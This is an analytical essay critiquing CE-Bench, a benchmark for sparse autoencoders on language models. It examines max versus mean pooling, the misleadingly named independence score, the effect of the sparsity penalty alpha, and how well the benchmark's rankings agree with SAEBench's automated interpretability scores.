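| Pooling | Pair agreement, fixed formula | Pair agreement, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 77.30% | 75.98% |
| Mean | 70.92% | 71.01% |
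| Outlier count | 56.29% | 72.34% |

The maximum is best in both columns, but the outlier count drops from second place to barely better than chance. A likely reason is that the fixed formula always gives a higher score for a higher count, while a regression can give the count a negative weight. In the first version, SAEs with higher independence scores under this pooling did get lower predicted interpretability. So the count may help predict SAEBench's ranking, but with the opposite sign to the one CE-Bench uses.

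Sparsity alone correctly orders 800 of the 1,128 pairs formed by the 48 SAEs, or 70.92 per cent, so these percentages overstate how much the scores add. With fitted weights, adding the max-pooled scores to sparsity raises the count to 857, adding the outlier counts raises it to 816, and adding the means raises it to 801. In the published comparison, the result for mean pooling is identical to the result for sparsity alone, so it may be weak evidence about averaging.

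Both versions take the maximum for C and for I separately, so the two can come from different latents, as they do on the "computer" pair. Gulko and colleagues also tried a joint score, which adds each latent's difference and departure and takes the largest sum, so it favours a single latent that does well on both. When they added it to the regression as a fourth input, pair agreement fell from 75.98 to 74.29 per cent, which they attribute to redundancy or noise. The drop is weak evidence against the joint score, because the regression minimises squared error rather than maximising pair agreement. They fitted the regression on the same 48 SAEs that they used to measure agreement, so the extra input can't have increased the squared error on those SAEs, but it could still lower pair agreement. They did not report how the joint score ranks SAEs by itself.

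### Independence in the statistical sense

The name "independence score" is misleading. In statistics, two latents are independent if the value of one gives no information about the value of the other. If one fires on 25 per cent of tokens and the other on 20 per cent, independence requires that they fire together on 5 per cent (0.25 × 0.20). CE-Bench never compares one latent with another, so it can't measure this. If the SAE in the example had an exact copy of latent 1, the two would be completely dependent, but I for computer would still be 3.0.

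A high independence score doesn't mean a latent belongs to only one subject, either. For "elder brother", Gulko and colleagues report that the winning latent responds to family-related words in general, according to its description on Neuronpedia. Such a latent would presumably also respond to stories about mothers and cousins. If it has a total of 100 on each of 50 subjects and 0 on the rest of the 1,000, its average is 5, and it departs from that average by 95 on each of the 50. A latent that responds only to elder brothers, with a total of 90, departs from its average by 89.9, so the broader latent scores higher.

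The simplest measure of statistical dependence is correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for independent latents. Over the six stories in the example, the correlation between the computer latent and the river latent is −0.36. They are dependent because each has its own subject, so when one is high, the other is low. This effect almost disappears in a large dataset. If there are 1,000 subjects and two latents each fire on a different one, their correlation is about −0.001.

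Correlation only detects relationships that follow a straight line. Suppose that latent A has the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and that latent B fires only when A is 1. Their correlation is zero, although anyone who knows A also knows B. Mutual information does detect this. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

MI(A, B) = Σ p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

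The sum runs over all combinations of values, and p is how often each one occurs. When A and B are independent, p(a, b) equals p(a) × p(b), so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero. For the two latents here, mutual information is 0.92 bits, which equals the total uncertainty about B.

Mutual information is harder to estimate when the values are continuous. *A Stable Neural Statistical Dependence Estimator for Autoencoder Feature Analysis* (2026) argues that the dependence between an autoencoder's inputs and its features is undefined in a fixed network without noise. The paper assumes Gaussian noise to get around this, and adds that the usual neural estimators are unstable. For two latents, a researcher can avoid most of the difficulty by recording only whether each one is on or off, though this ignores how strongly they fire. Even then, 16,000 latents form about 128 million pairs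 to compare.

Decoder similarity takes less compute because it needs no text. It is the cosine of the angle between the directions that two latents add to the reconstruction, so 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.6. A value close to 1 is a good sign that two latents are near-duplicates. A low value is weak evidence about whether they fire together, because latents at right angles can still be active on exactly the same tokens. Some overlap is also unavoidable, since the Welch bound implies that any 65,000 directions in a 2,304-dimensional space include at least one pair with an absolute similarity of 0.02 or more.

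It isn't clear that an SAE's latents should be independent. Features of real text often occur together, as "computer" and "keyboard" do, and an SAE that represents both correctly will have correlated latents. However, dependence between features can distort the latents themselves. *Feature Hedging* (2025) studies a model with two features at right angles, which fire with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.20, and an SAE with only one latent. When the features are independent, the latent learns the first one perfectly, and the decoder's offset absorbs the second at its average strength of 0.20.

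Correlation between the features would change this. Suppose the second feature is present half the time when the first is present and a tenth of the time when the first is absent, which keeps its overall probability at 0.20. Suppose also that the latent fires exactly when the first feature is present. To minimise squared error, the SAE should reconstruct the second feature at a strength of 0.5 when the latent is on and 0.1 when it is off. The offset supplies 0.1 in both cases, so the latent has to supply the other 0.4 when it is on. Its direction therefore becomes the first feature plus 0.4 times the second, which mixes the two. If the features were independent, both strengths would be 0.20 and the offset would supply the full amount. Neither of CE-Bench's scores would penalise the latent for being mixed.

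Before SAEs, researchers on image models worked on a similar problem, called disentanglement. They wanted each unit of a network to capture one factor of an image, such as shape or colour, and they invented several metrics to measure this. One of them, the mutual information gap, takes a factor's mutual information with the most informative unit, subtracts its mutual information with the second most informative, and divides by the factor's entropy. If the top unit shares 1.5 bits with shape, the next shares 0.3, and shape has 2 bits of entropy, the gap is 0.6. The metric measures how far information about a factor is concentrated in one unit, which is closer to what people hope for from an SAE than independence is. But it requires a list of the true factors, which nobody has for a language model.

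In the best-known criticism, Locatello and others (2019) proved that, without further assumptions about the model or the data, no method can recover the true factors from unlabelled data just by making its units independent. For example, if two factors are independent and follow the same bell curve, their sum and difference are also independent, so you can't tell from independence which pair is the real one. The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled ones without labels. The random seed and the training settings often mattered more than the choice of method.

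SAEs are in a somewhat better position because their decoders are linear and sparse features are far from normally distributed, so adding and subtracting two features would usually produce detectable dependence. Measuring disentanglement is still difficult in practice. Chanin checked SAEBench's metrics for noise between repeated runs, agreement with the ground truth on synthetic data, and ability to distinguish earlier from later stages of training. Two metrics related to disentanglement, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings, and he advises against using either to evaluate SAEs.

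## Combining the two scores with a sparsity penalty

CE-Bench's final score adds the contrastive and independence scores and subtracts a penalty:

score = C + I − α × S

S is the SAE's sparsity term and α is its weight, which Gulko and colleagues set to 0.25. They include the penalty because earlier work had found a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and because SAEs with a higher S were consistently less interpretable in their own early experiments.

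The first reason, the trade-off, doesn't support the penalty, because SAEs with fewer active latents reconstruct the activations less well, which if anything favours dense SAEs. That leaves the second reason, which is an observed pattern and not an argument about what makes a latent readable. Gulko and colleagues hoped that using this pattern would bring their ranking closer to SAEBench's. They tried several values of α on the validation SAEs and kept the one that agreed best.

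The penalty began as a substitute for fitted weights. In the first version of the paper, Gulko and colleagues fitted a regression to SAEBench's scores and reached a pair agreement of 75.98 per cent. Subtracting S from the unweighted average of C and I did almost as well, at 74.82 per cent. They fairly called this simpler method unsupervised, because it has no weights to fit. The published formula has a weight to fit, so the claim in its appendix that CE-Bench approximates SAEBench's rankings "with no supervision" is no longer quite right.

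### What S measures

The published paper doesn't give a formula for S. The obvious candidates are L0 and the fraction of latents that are active, which is L0 divided by the SAE's width. For an SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 100, S would be 100 under the first definition and about 0.0015 under the second.

Under both readings, a higher S means a denser SAE, although "higher sparsity" normally means the opposite. The results are consistent with this, since ranking SAEs by −S alone puts 70.92 per cent of pairs in SAEBench's order, and SAEBench's automated interpretability score tends to be higher for SAEs with a low L0. Someone who reimplements the formula from the word "sparsity" could easily subtract the share of latents that are switched off (0.9985 in this example), which would give denser SAEs a higher combined score.

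The size of the penalty suggests that it uses L0 rather than L0 divided by width. With L0 between 20 and 200 and widths between 4,000 and 65,000, that fraction lies between 0.0003 and 0.05, so at α = 0.25 the penalty would be at most 0.0125. On the "computer" pair, C and I add up to about 305. If scores like that go into the formula without normalisation, such a small penalty would almost never change which of two SAEs ranks higher. But raising α from 0 to 0.25 increases pair agreement by seven percentage points, so the penalty must reorder many SAEs. A quarter of L0 is between 5 and 50, which is enough to do that.

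One result fits better if S is a fraction than if it is L0. Gulko and colleagues compared 15 JumpReLU SAEs of three widths and found the lowest S in the widest ones. If S is a fraction, this follows almost entirely from width, because an L0 of 100 is 2.5 per cent of 4,000 latents but only 0.15 per cent of 65,000. If S is L0, the widest SAEs must have had fewer active latents, which is possible but needs a separate explanation. S is still more likely to be L0, and checking the released code should settle the question.

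### How alpha decides a ranking

Suppose SAE P has C + I = 1.30 and S = 0.9, while SAE Q has C + I = 1.15 and S = 0.1. These values are on an arbitrary scale. P scores higher on the stories but is much denser.

| α | P | Q | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | 1.15 | P |
| 0.1 | 1.21 | 1.14 | P |
| 0.25 | 1.075 | 1.125 | Q |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.05 | Q |

P leads by 0.15 on C + I, but its S is higher by 0.8, so the order flips at α = 0.15 / 0.8, or about 0.19, where the penalty cancels P's lead. This threshold differs between pairs of SAEs, and if one SAE has both a higher C + I and a lower S, no positive α can change the order. Choosing α means deciding how much contrast and independence an SAE must gain to justify one more active latent.

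That exchange rate depends on the scale of the latent values. If one SAE has C + I = 300 and an L0 of 100, and another has 290 and 40, the second scores higher when α is above 10 / 60, or about 0.17. At α = 0.25, the scores are 275 for the first and 280 for the second. If both SAEs produced latent values twice as large, C + I would double to 600 and 580, but L0 would stay the same because it only counts active latents. The threshold would rise to about 0.33, so at α = 0.25 the first SAE would score higher, with 575 to the second's 570.

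An α that suits one layer of one model may therefore be too large or too small elsewhere. Gulko and colleagues chose α = 0.25 using a set of SAEs, mostly for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, then used the same value to compare layers from 0 to 25.

### What each part contributes

Gulko and colleagues also rank the 48 validation SAEs by each part of the formula separately. Alongside pair agreement, they report the Spearman correlation, which compares the two rankings, and the Pearson correlation, which compares the scores.

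| Score | Pair agreement | Pairs out of 1,128 | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 65.07% | 734 | 0.4327 | 0.5149 |
| I | 70.92% | 800 | 0.5686 | 0.5900 |
| −S | 70.92% | 800 | 0.5838 | 0.5426 |
| C + I | 70.12% | 791 | 0.5536 | 0.6048 |
| C + I − S | 75.53% | 852 | 0.6833 | 0.6176 |
| C + I − 0.25 × S | 77.30% | 872 | 0.7081 | 0.7046 |

Sparsity alone matches SAEBench's ranking slightly better than C + I does. The gap is only nine of the 1,128 pairs of SAEs, which one SAE could cause by moving nine places, and the Pearson correlation favours C + I, so it is fairest to call this a tie. A tie weakens the case for CE-Bench, because computing C and I takes 5,000 story pairs, whereas anyone who has trained an SAE already knows its L0.

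The first version also gives a result for α = 2, because subtracting S from the average of C and I produces the same ranking as subtracting 2S from their sum. Its agreement is 74.82 per cent, or 844 pairs, compared with 791 pairs at α = 0, 872 at 0.25 and 852 at 1. For a very large α, S alone determines the ranking, and agreement is 800 pairs. A moderate penalty clearly helps, and its exact weight matters less than having one. Gulko and colleagues describe their search as non-exhaustive, so the best value could be anywhere near 0.25.

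#### Mean pooling and the penalty

With mean pooling, the combined score matches −S to the last digit on all three measures. The most likely explanation is that the penalty was much larger than the mean-pooled scores. In the earlier example, where 20 of 16,000 latents change by 10, the average change is only 0.0125. If S is L0, one extra active latent adds 0.25 to the penalty, which is 20 times as much. The combined score would then be almost exactly −0.25 × S and would rank SAEs as −S does. This explanation is inferred from the numbers, and copying a row into the wrong table could also produce identical results.

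If swamping occurred, the published comparison did not test mean pooling on equal terms. The regression in the first version is better evidence against mean pooling, because it could give small numbers a large weight and still gained only one pair from the means.

#### Do the parts complement each other?

Gulko and colleagues respond to the weak results for the separate parts with two claims, that C and I provide "complementary benefits" and that a mild sparsity penalty regularises the total.

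The evidence that C and I complement each other is thin. Adding C to I lowers pair agreement from 800 pairs to 791, and the Spearman correlation falls too, although the Pearson correlation rises a little. The regressions in the first version look similar:

| Inputs to the regression | Pair agreement | Pairs in SAEBench's order |
|---|---|---|
| S | 70.92% | 800 |
| C and S | 75.18% | 848 |
| I and S | 75.53% | 852 |
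| C, I and S | 75.98% | 857 |

Adding either score to the sparsity penalty gains about 50 pairs over sparsity alone. Adding the other score as well gains only five or nine more. For ranking these SAEs, C and I are nearly interchangeable, perhaps because both rise when a latent fires strongly in one story and hardly anywhere else.

The story scores and sparsity do complement each other. The published correlations make it possible to work out by how much. Write r₁ for the correlation of C + I with SAEBench's score (0.6048) and r₂ for that of −S (0.5426). Let k be the standard deviation of S across the 48 SAEs divided by that of C + I, and let ρ be the correlation between C + I and −S. The combined score's correlation with SAEBench is then

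r(α) = (r₁ + αk × r₂) / √(1 + (αk)² + 2αk × ρ)

The table gives r(0.25) = 0.7046 and r(1) = 0.6176, which give two equations in k and ρ. Their solution is k ≈ 4.8 and ρ ≈ 0.31, assuming that all rows use the same SAEs and the same values of C, I and S.

A correlation of 0.31 is low, so C + I carries information that sparsity lacks, which explains why the combination beats both. According to the formula, the Pearson correlation is highest, at 0.71, when α is about 0.17, so α = 0.25 was a good choice by this measure.

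With k = 4.8, CE-Bench's penalty at α = 0.25 varies 1.2 times as much between SAEs as C + I does (0.25 × 4.8), so it is not mild. The combined score correlates at 0.85 with −S and 0.77 with C + I. At α = 1, its correlation with −S is 0.98. A k of 4.8 is also further evidence that S is L0. If S were a fraction of at most 0.05, C + I could differ between SAEs by only about 0.005, even though it is about 305 on a single story pair.

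Gulko and colleagues report as a finding that SAEs with a higher S get lower CE-Bench scores. This would very likely happen for any set of SAEs, because the formula subtracts S and the penalty varies so much. They also find that wider SAEs score higher, but some of that advantage comes from a smaller penalty, since the widest SAEs had the lowest S as well as the highest C and I.

### Whether sparser is better

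The penalty is linear, so it sets no optimal level of sparsity. If S is L0, cutting the number of active latents by one adds 0.25 to the score, whether the SAE goes from 200 to 199 or from 2 to 1. Only C and I can offset this gain, but both depend solely on the largest value among the latents, which need not fall when an SAE becomes sparser.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with a higher or lower L0 learns the wrong features. They trained SAEs on artificial activations for which they knew every feature and the average number active at once, which they call the true L0.

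Their smallest model has five orthogonal features. Each is active 40 per cent of the time, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, which are uncorrelated with one another. A batch-top-k SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. They then started training from this correct solution with L0 set to 1.8, which is possible because batch-top-k fixes only the average over a batch. The SAE moved away from the solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature. When the correlation was −0.4, they picked up a negative amount of it, and with no correlation there was no mixing. Below an L0 of about 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

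Negative mixing may be more troublesome in real text, because most subjects are unrelated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that also contains a negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

#### Why training favours the mixture

A two-feature case shows why the SAE moves away from a correct solution. It is a version of the setting in which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that too low an L0 causes mixing. The features are the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with strength 1. Each occurs alone on 20 per cent of tokens, both occur together on 40 per cent, and neither occurs on the other 20 per cent. The true L0 is 1.2, but the SAE may use only one latent per token. It uses the latent whose direction best matches the token, with a value equal to the strength of the match.

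If the two latents are the correct features, the SAE reconstructs every token perfectly except those with both features. On those tokens it has to leave one feature out, which gives a squared error of 1. The average error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

If the first latent's direction is changed to (0.8, 0.6), it mixes the two features. When the first feature occurs alone, the latent has the value 0.8, the reconstruction is (0.64, 0.48), and the squared error is 0.36. When both features occur, the value is 1.4, the reconstruction is (1.12, 0.84), and the squared error is 0.04. The second feature still has its own latent when it occurs alone, so this case adds no error. The average error is 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.088, less than a quarter of the error with the correct latents.

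Nothing in CE-Bench offsets this. On tokens with both features, the mixed latent has a value of 1.4, whereas a correct latent would have a value of 1. If both features occur in one story and neither occurs in the other, mixing them raises C and also allows a lower S.

#### Too low and too high

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18 on a larger artificial model, which has 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. At 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct. At 5, every latent was wrong to some degree, yet the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that they built from the true features and limited to the same L0. Anyone choosing between these two by reconstruction error would have rejected the correct one.

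An SAE that starts out too sparse may not recover even if L0 is raised later in training. Raising L0 from 2 to 11 during training left many latents wrong, while lowering it from 20 to 11 still produced the correct features.

The true L0 of a real language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use overlap between decoder directions as an indirect sign. Directions should overlap more when many latents contain a bit of the same feature. They measure this overlap as the absolute cosine similarity averaged over all pairs of latents, and in the 50-feature model it was lowest at the true L0. They then trained batch-top-k SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks also peaked at around 200.

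Many publicly shared SAEs have an L0 below 100, and CE-Bench would favour them. If S is L0 and α is 0.25, an SAE with an L0 of 200 loses 50 points and one with an L0 of 20 loses 5, so the denser SAE needs a C + I that is 45 points higher to get the same score.

The evidence for 200 is weaker than the evidence from artificial data. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the overlap barely changed over a wide range above 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the overlap to rule out an L0 that is too low, not to find an exact optimum. They tested only a few layers, and their artificial features are all simple directions. Sparse probing measures whether latents carry a concept, not whether a person can understand them.

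SAEBench's automated interpretability score, meanwhile, tends to be higher when L0 is low. Both results can be right. A latent that is mostly about French poetry, with small amounts of twenty other things mixed in, could still be easy to describe from the passages on which it fires most strongly. It would also detect French poetry less well than a clean latent, and changing it would have side effects on the model. Karvonen and colleagues find that gains on proxy metrics don't reliably lead to better practical performance. Gulko and colleagues tune α to match one such metric, so their score also tends to be higher for sparse SAEs, including in any cases where that is a mistake.

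One could give the penalty an optimum by replacing S with the distance from a target, |L0 − L0*|. With a target of 200 and the same α, an L0 of either 20 or 380 would receive a penalty of 45 points. Since too low an L0 did more damage than too high a one in the artificial data, the penalty should probably be steeper below the target.

The target L0 is hard to choose. It depends on the width of the SAE, because a narrow SAE can't represent as many features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for their 50 features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6. A single SAE may not even have one correct value. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, compared with an L0 of 200, an L0 of 750 seemed to make some latents cleaner and others more mixed, which suggests that it was too low for some latents and too high for others.

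## Checking the combined score against an established benchmark

Gulko and colleagues collected 93 published SAEs and trained none of their own. Of the 93, 48 already had automated interpretability scores from SAEBench. They used these 48 as the validation set, comparing the CE-Bench and SAEBench rankings. The other 45 had no such scores, so there is nothing to check their CE-Bench results against.

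### How close the two rankings are

The 48 SAEs form 48 × 47 / 2 = 1,128 pairs. The two benchmarks rank 872 of these in the same order and 256 in opposite orders, which gives the reported pair agreement of 77.30 per cent. This percentage looks better than it is because guessing would get half the pairs right on average. Kendall's tau corrects for this by subtracting the disagreements from the agreements and dividing by the number of pairs, so that chance agreement scores zero. If there are no ties, tau is (872 − 256) / 1,128, or 0.55.

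The Spearman correlation depends on how far each SAE moves between the two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an SAE's two ranks and n is 48. A correlation of 0.7081 therefore corresponds to a typical difference (root mean square) of 10.6 places, compared with 19.6 for two unrelated rankings.

| Ranking | Pairs in SAEBench's order | Kendall's tau | Typical difference in rank |
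|---|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | 564 | 0 | 19.6 places |
| C + I | 791 | 0.40 | 13.1 places |
| Sparsity alone (−S) | 800 | 0.42 | 12.6 places |
| C + I − 0.25 × S | 872 | 0.55 | 10.6 places |

Chance can't explain the agreement between the combined score and the benchmark. For random orderings of 48 independent items, tau has a standard deviation of about 0.10, so the combined score's tau of 0.55 is more than five standard deviations above chance. But the tau for sparsity alone is more than four standard deviations above chance. The combined score agrees with the benchmark on 72 more pairs of SAEs than sparsity does. Each SAE belongs to 47 pairs, so two badly placed SAEs could account for that difference.

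The Pearson correlation is more favorable to CE-Bench. A straight-line fit on the combined score accounts for 50 per cent of the variance in SAEBench's scores (the square of the correlation), compared with 29 per cent for a fit on sparsity alone.

### Tuning and testing on the same SAEs

Gulko and colleagues chose α = 0.25 because it gave the best agreement on these 48 SAEs, then reported the agreement on the same 48. They describe no held-out set, so the published figure is probably a little too high.

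Tuning α can't have inflated the agreement with SAEBench much, because α is the only weight and α = 1 already gets 852 pairs right, 20 fewer than the tuned value. Other choices, including using max pooling and keeping the sparsity term, also drew on agreement with SAEBench. The published numbers aren't enough to work out their combined effect.

A fairer test would choose α on five types of SAE, measure agreement on the sixth, and repeat this for each type. A harder test would use another language model, such as Pythia-160M, for which Karvonen and colleagues also scored SAEs. The setting α = 0.25 may well fail there, because the size of latent activations can differ greatly between models. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports that latents reach single-digit values in an SAE for Pythia-160M, but hundreds or thousands in one for Apertus-8B.

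If S is L0, the scores are not normalised, and no latent on Pythia exceeds 10, then C is at most 10 and I at most 20. Raising L0 from 20 to 160 would increase the penalty by 35 points, more than the 30-point maximum of C + I, so sparsity would decide every comparison between SAEs with those two L0 values. On Apertus, C + I could be so large that the penalty hardly mattered.

### Agreement between groups and within them

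Thirty-six of the 48 SAEs have the same width, come from the same layer of the same model, and differ only in type and sparsity, so the 48 are not separate experiments. Karvonen and colleagues trained each type at six target values of L0, doubling from 20 to 640. Six types at six values would make 36, so the 36 SAEs are probably this grid or something close to it.

Such a grid has 630 pairs, and in 540 of them the two SAEs have different target sparsities. The other 90 compare two types at the same target, the comparison that matters most to someone designing an SAE. A score that ordered the 540 correctly and did no better than chance on the 90 would still be right on about 585 pairs, or 93 per cent. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many evaluation results correlate strongly with sparsity, and recommend comparing designs at several sparsity levels.

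The following invented example has four dense SAEs and four sparse ones. Rank 8 is the best.

| SAE | Group | CE-Bench rank | SAEBench rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dense | 1 | 2 |
| B | Dense | 2 | 4 |
| C | Dense | 3 | 1 |
| D | Dense | 4 | 3 |
| E | Sparse | 5 | 6 |
| F | Sparse | 6 | 8 |
| G | Sparse | 7 | 5 |
| H | Sparse | 8 | 7 |

Both benchmarks rank every sparse SAE above every dense one, so they agree on all 16 pairs that mix the groups. Within each group, they agree on three of the six pairs, and the correlation is zero. Overall, they agree on 22 of 28 pairs, or 79 per cent, with a Spearman correlation of 0.76. Both figures are slightly higher than the published ones, but using either benchmark to predict which of two sparse SAEs the other ranks higher would be no more accurate than chance.

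The published data are probably not as bad as this. C + I correlates at about 0.31 with −S, as calculated earlier from the published figures, and we can use this to remove the linear effect of sparsity. C + I then still correlates at about 0.55 with SAEBench's score. The remaining correlation could still come from differences between autoencoder types or widths, and a linear correction may remove too little of sparsity's effect when L0 varies 32-fold.

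The grouping also makes the results less certain. With 48 independent SAEs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the Pearson correlation of 0.7046 would run from about 0.53 to 0.82. If SAEs of the same type are so similar that the set provides only as much information as 16 independent ones, the interval would run from about 0.32 to 0.89. Computing pair agreement within each type and within each level of L0 would answer most of these questions without new data.

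### Findings about types, widths and layers

Gulko and colleagues go on to use CE-Bench for four comparisons between SAEs, all for Gemma-2-2B.

| Comparison | SAEs | Highest CE-Bench scores | SAEBench scores to check against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | 36 with 65,000 latents, layer 12 | Top-k and p-anneal | Yes |
| Width | 15 JumpReLU, layer 12 | 65,000 latents, then 16,000, then 4,000 | Yes |
| Part of the layer | JumpReLU with 16,000 latents, layer 12 | No clear difference | No |
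| Depth | JumpReLU with 16,000 latents, layers 0 to 25 | Layers 10 and 15 | No |

Five SAEs appear in both of the first two comparisons, which therefore cover 46 of the 48 validation SAEs.

#### Types

Gulko and colleagues say that the high scores for top-k and p-anneal match SAEBench closely, but the match is weaker evidence because they tuned α on the same SAEs. The types may also differ in sparsity. A top-k SAE hits its target L0 exactly, while Karvonen and colleagues note that SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty may miss theirs. CE-Bench would give a smaller penalty to a type whose SAEs happened to be sparser.

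The comparison also leaves out Matryoshka SAEs, the strongest type in SAEBench on several other metrics. Gulko and colleagues say they lacked SAEBench interpretability scores for them. But Karvonen and colleagues report such scores for Matryoshka SAEs of this width, so perhaps the release that Gulko and colleagues used did not include them.

#### Widths

The finding that wider SAEs score higher agrees with Karvonen and colleagues, who found that automated interpretability generally rises with width for every type of SAE. The result is not settled, though, because Van der Ben and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger SAEs were harder to explain and scored lower.

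Gulko and colleagues also conclude that wider SAEs are better at disentangling features, but SAEBench's other metrics conflict with this. As width grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, feature absorption got worse for all types, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and most types got worse at removing spurious correlations. This last result may be because switching off 20 latents affects a smaller fraction of a wide SAE, but types other than Matryoshka mostly still got worse with width when Karvonen and colleagues switched off up to 500. They suspect that wide SAEs split one concept over many latents. Each latent may be easy to describe, which would explain why interpretability improves with width.

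#### Layers

For the other two comparisons, Gulko and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. They compared SAEs for three places in layer 12: the attention part, which moves information between tokens; the MLP, which processes each token separately; and the residual stream, the running total to which both add their output. The scores followed similar trends in all three. They describe this as evidence that the choice of place matters little, but CE-Bench might also fail to detect a real difference.

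To study depth, van der Ben and colleagues used the residual stream at layers 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. The peak in the middle layers is plausible, and they cite work in which latents from later layers were harder to explain. But activation size varies from layer to layer, which changes both the unnormalised scores and the effect of a fixed α, and this alone could produce a peak.

A partial check may be possible because Karvonen and colleagues ran SAEBench on Gemma Scope SAEs for layers 5, 12 and 19. On other metrics, they found that the best depth depends on the task. Sparse probing improved in later layers, whereas unlearning worked best in earlier ones and scored close to zero at layer 19. CE-Bench does not provide enough support for a general recommendation to use middle layers.

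### Four descriptions from Neuronpedia

Gulko and colleagues also cite the Neuronpedia descriptions of four winning latents as support. Three are the latents already mentioned for "atomic nucleus", "digital signal" and "elder brother". The fourth had the highest independence score for "majority", and its description mentions numbers and statistical terms, as well as sentence endings and punctuation.

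The descriptions match their subjects, but only loosely. "Numbers or statistical terms", the description for a majority, and "numerical data or measurements", the description for a digital signal, could be swapped and would fit about as well. Gulko and colleagues also don't say how they picked the four examples. With two scores on each of 5,000 story pairs, every SAE has 10,000 top-scoring latents to choose from (many of them presumably repeats), and some would fit their subjects by luck.

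All four come from one SAE for the attention part of layer 12, which is not in the validation set. Even if every winner in that SAE had a perfect description, this would show only that max pooling finds readable latents. It would not show whether the other latents are readable, or whether an SAE with a higher score is more readable.

A more convincing test would be to show people the description of a winning latent, without the scores or stories, and ask them to pick the subject from a list of ten, then repeat this with random latents that were active on the same stories. If people did much better than chance (10 per cent) with the winners and clearly worse with the random latents, the scores would be selecting something meaningful. However, a language model normally writes the descriptions on Neuronpedia, so this test would bring back some of the dependence on language models that CE-Bench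 is meant to avoid.

### SAEBench as a yardstick

Gulko and colleagues call SAEBench's scores "ground truth", but Karvonen and colleagues caution that automated scores may miss what researchers learn by studying latents by hand. They add that earlier versions of this kind of evaluation often couldn't distinguish between SAE types.

Agreement with an imperfect yardstick proves surprisingly little about the thing it stands for. Suppose SAEBench's score had a correlation of 0.70 with people's judgements of the same SAEs. CE-Bench correlates at about 0.70 with SAEBench. The correlation between CE-Bench and people could then be anywhere in the range

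0.70 × 0.70 ± √((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.70²)) = 0.49 ± 0.51

which runs from −0.02 to 1.00. The middle of the range is more likely than either end, but only a direct comparison with human ratings could narrow it down.

#### A model that has learned nothing

One experiment by Karvonen and colleagues raises a concern about the benchmark. They trained top-k SAEs with 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, and another set on the same model with its initial random weights. The SAEs for the trained model got only slightly higher automated interpretability scores. Sparse probing, which tests for labelled concepts, separated the two sets clearly.

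This makes sense if the score measures how easy a latent is to describe. Even in a random network, the same word produces similar activations each time, so a latent can respond reliably to one word, and a judge can describe it accurately, without the latent reflecting anything a language model learns in training. Agreement with SAEBench therefore supports CE-Bench at most as a measure of how easy latents are to describe.

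#### A bonus for sparse SAEs

The scoring task may also favour sparse SAEs regardless of how readable their latents are. A judge that always answers "none" scores 71 per cent only if the latent is inactive on all ten random passages, and in a dense SAE the average latent is often active on some of them.

In an SAE with a width of 65,000, the average latent fires on 0.03 per cent of tokens at an L0 of 20 and on 1 per cent at an L0 of 640. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) gives the passage length as 21 tokens. If latents fired independently on each token, the average latent would be active on about 0.06 of the ten random passages in the sparse SAE and 1.9 in the dense one. The judge that always answers "none" would then score 71 per cent on the sparse SAE and 58 per cent on the dense one.

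The real effect is probably smaller, since activations come in clusters and a few very frequent latents account for much of a high L0. A real judge also reads the description, but it would have to recognise many weak activations to do equally well on the dense SAE. Some of the agreement between sparsity and SAEBench may come from this difference in the task, which also increases CE-Bench's agreement with SAEBench because CE-Bench subtracts S.

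#### How much the procedure matters

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much automated interpretability scores depend on how researchers produce them. They studied about 250 active latents in each of two batch-top-k SAEs, one for Pythia-160M and one for Apertus-8B. They varied the text corpus, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the description (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini) and the wording of the description. They also compared three SAE types. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

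They tested four scoring methods, including detection, where a judge decides which unmarked passages activate a latent. SAEBench uses a version of this. To measure reliability, they used the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

An ICC of 1 means that each latent keeps its score whatever the researchers change, and an ICC near 0 means that the scores say almost nothing lasting about individual latents. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor. The results for detection were:

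| What they varied | ICC, Pythia | ICC, Apertus | Share of variance, Pythia | Share of variance, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus (4) | 0.15 | 0.41 | 60% | 46% |
| Draw of examples (5) | 0.18 | 0.07 | 20% | 17% |
| Describing model (2) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 11% | 9% |
| Wording (3 paraphrases) | 0.82 | 0.93 | 8% | 13% |
| SAE type (3) | – | – | 1% | 15% |

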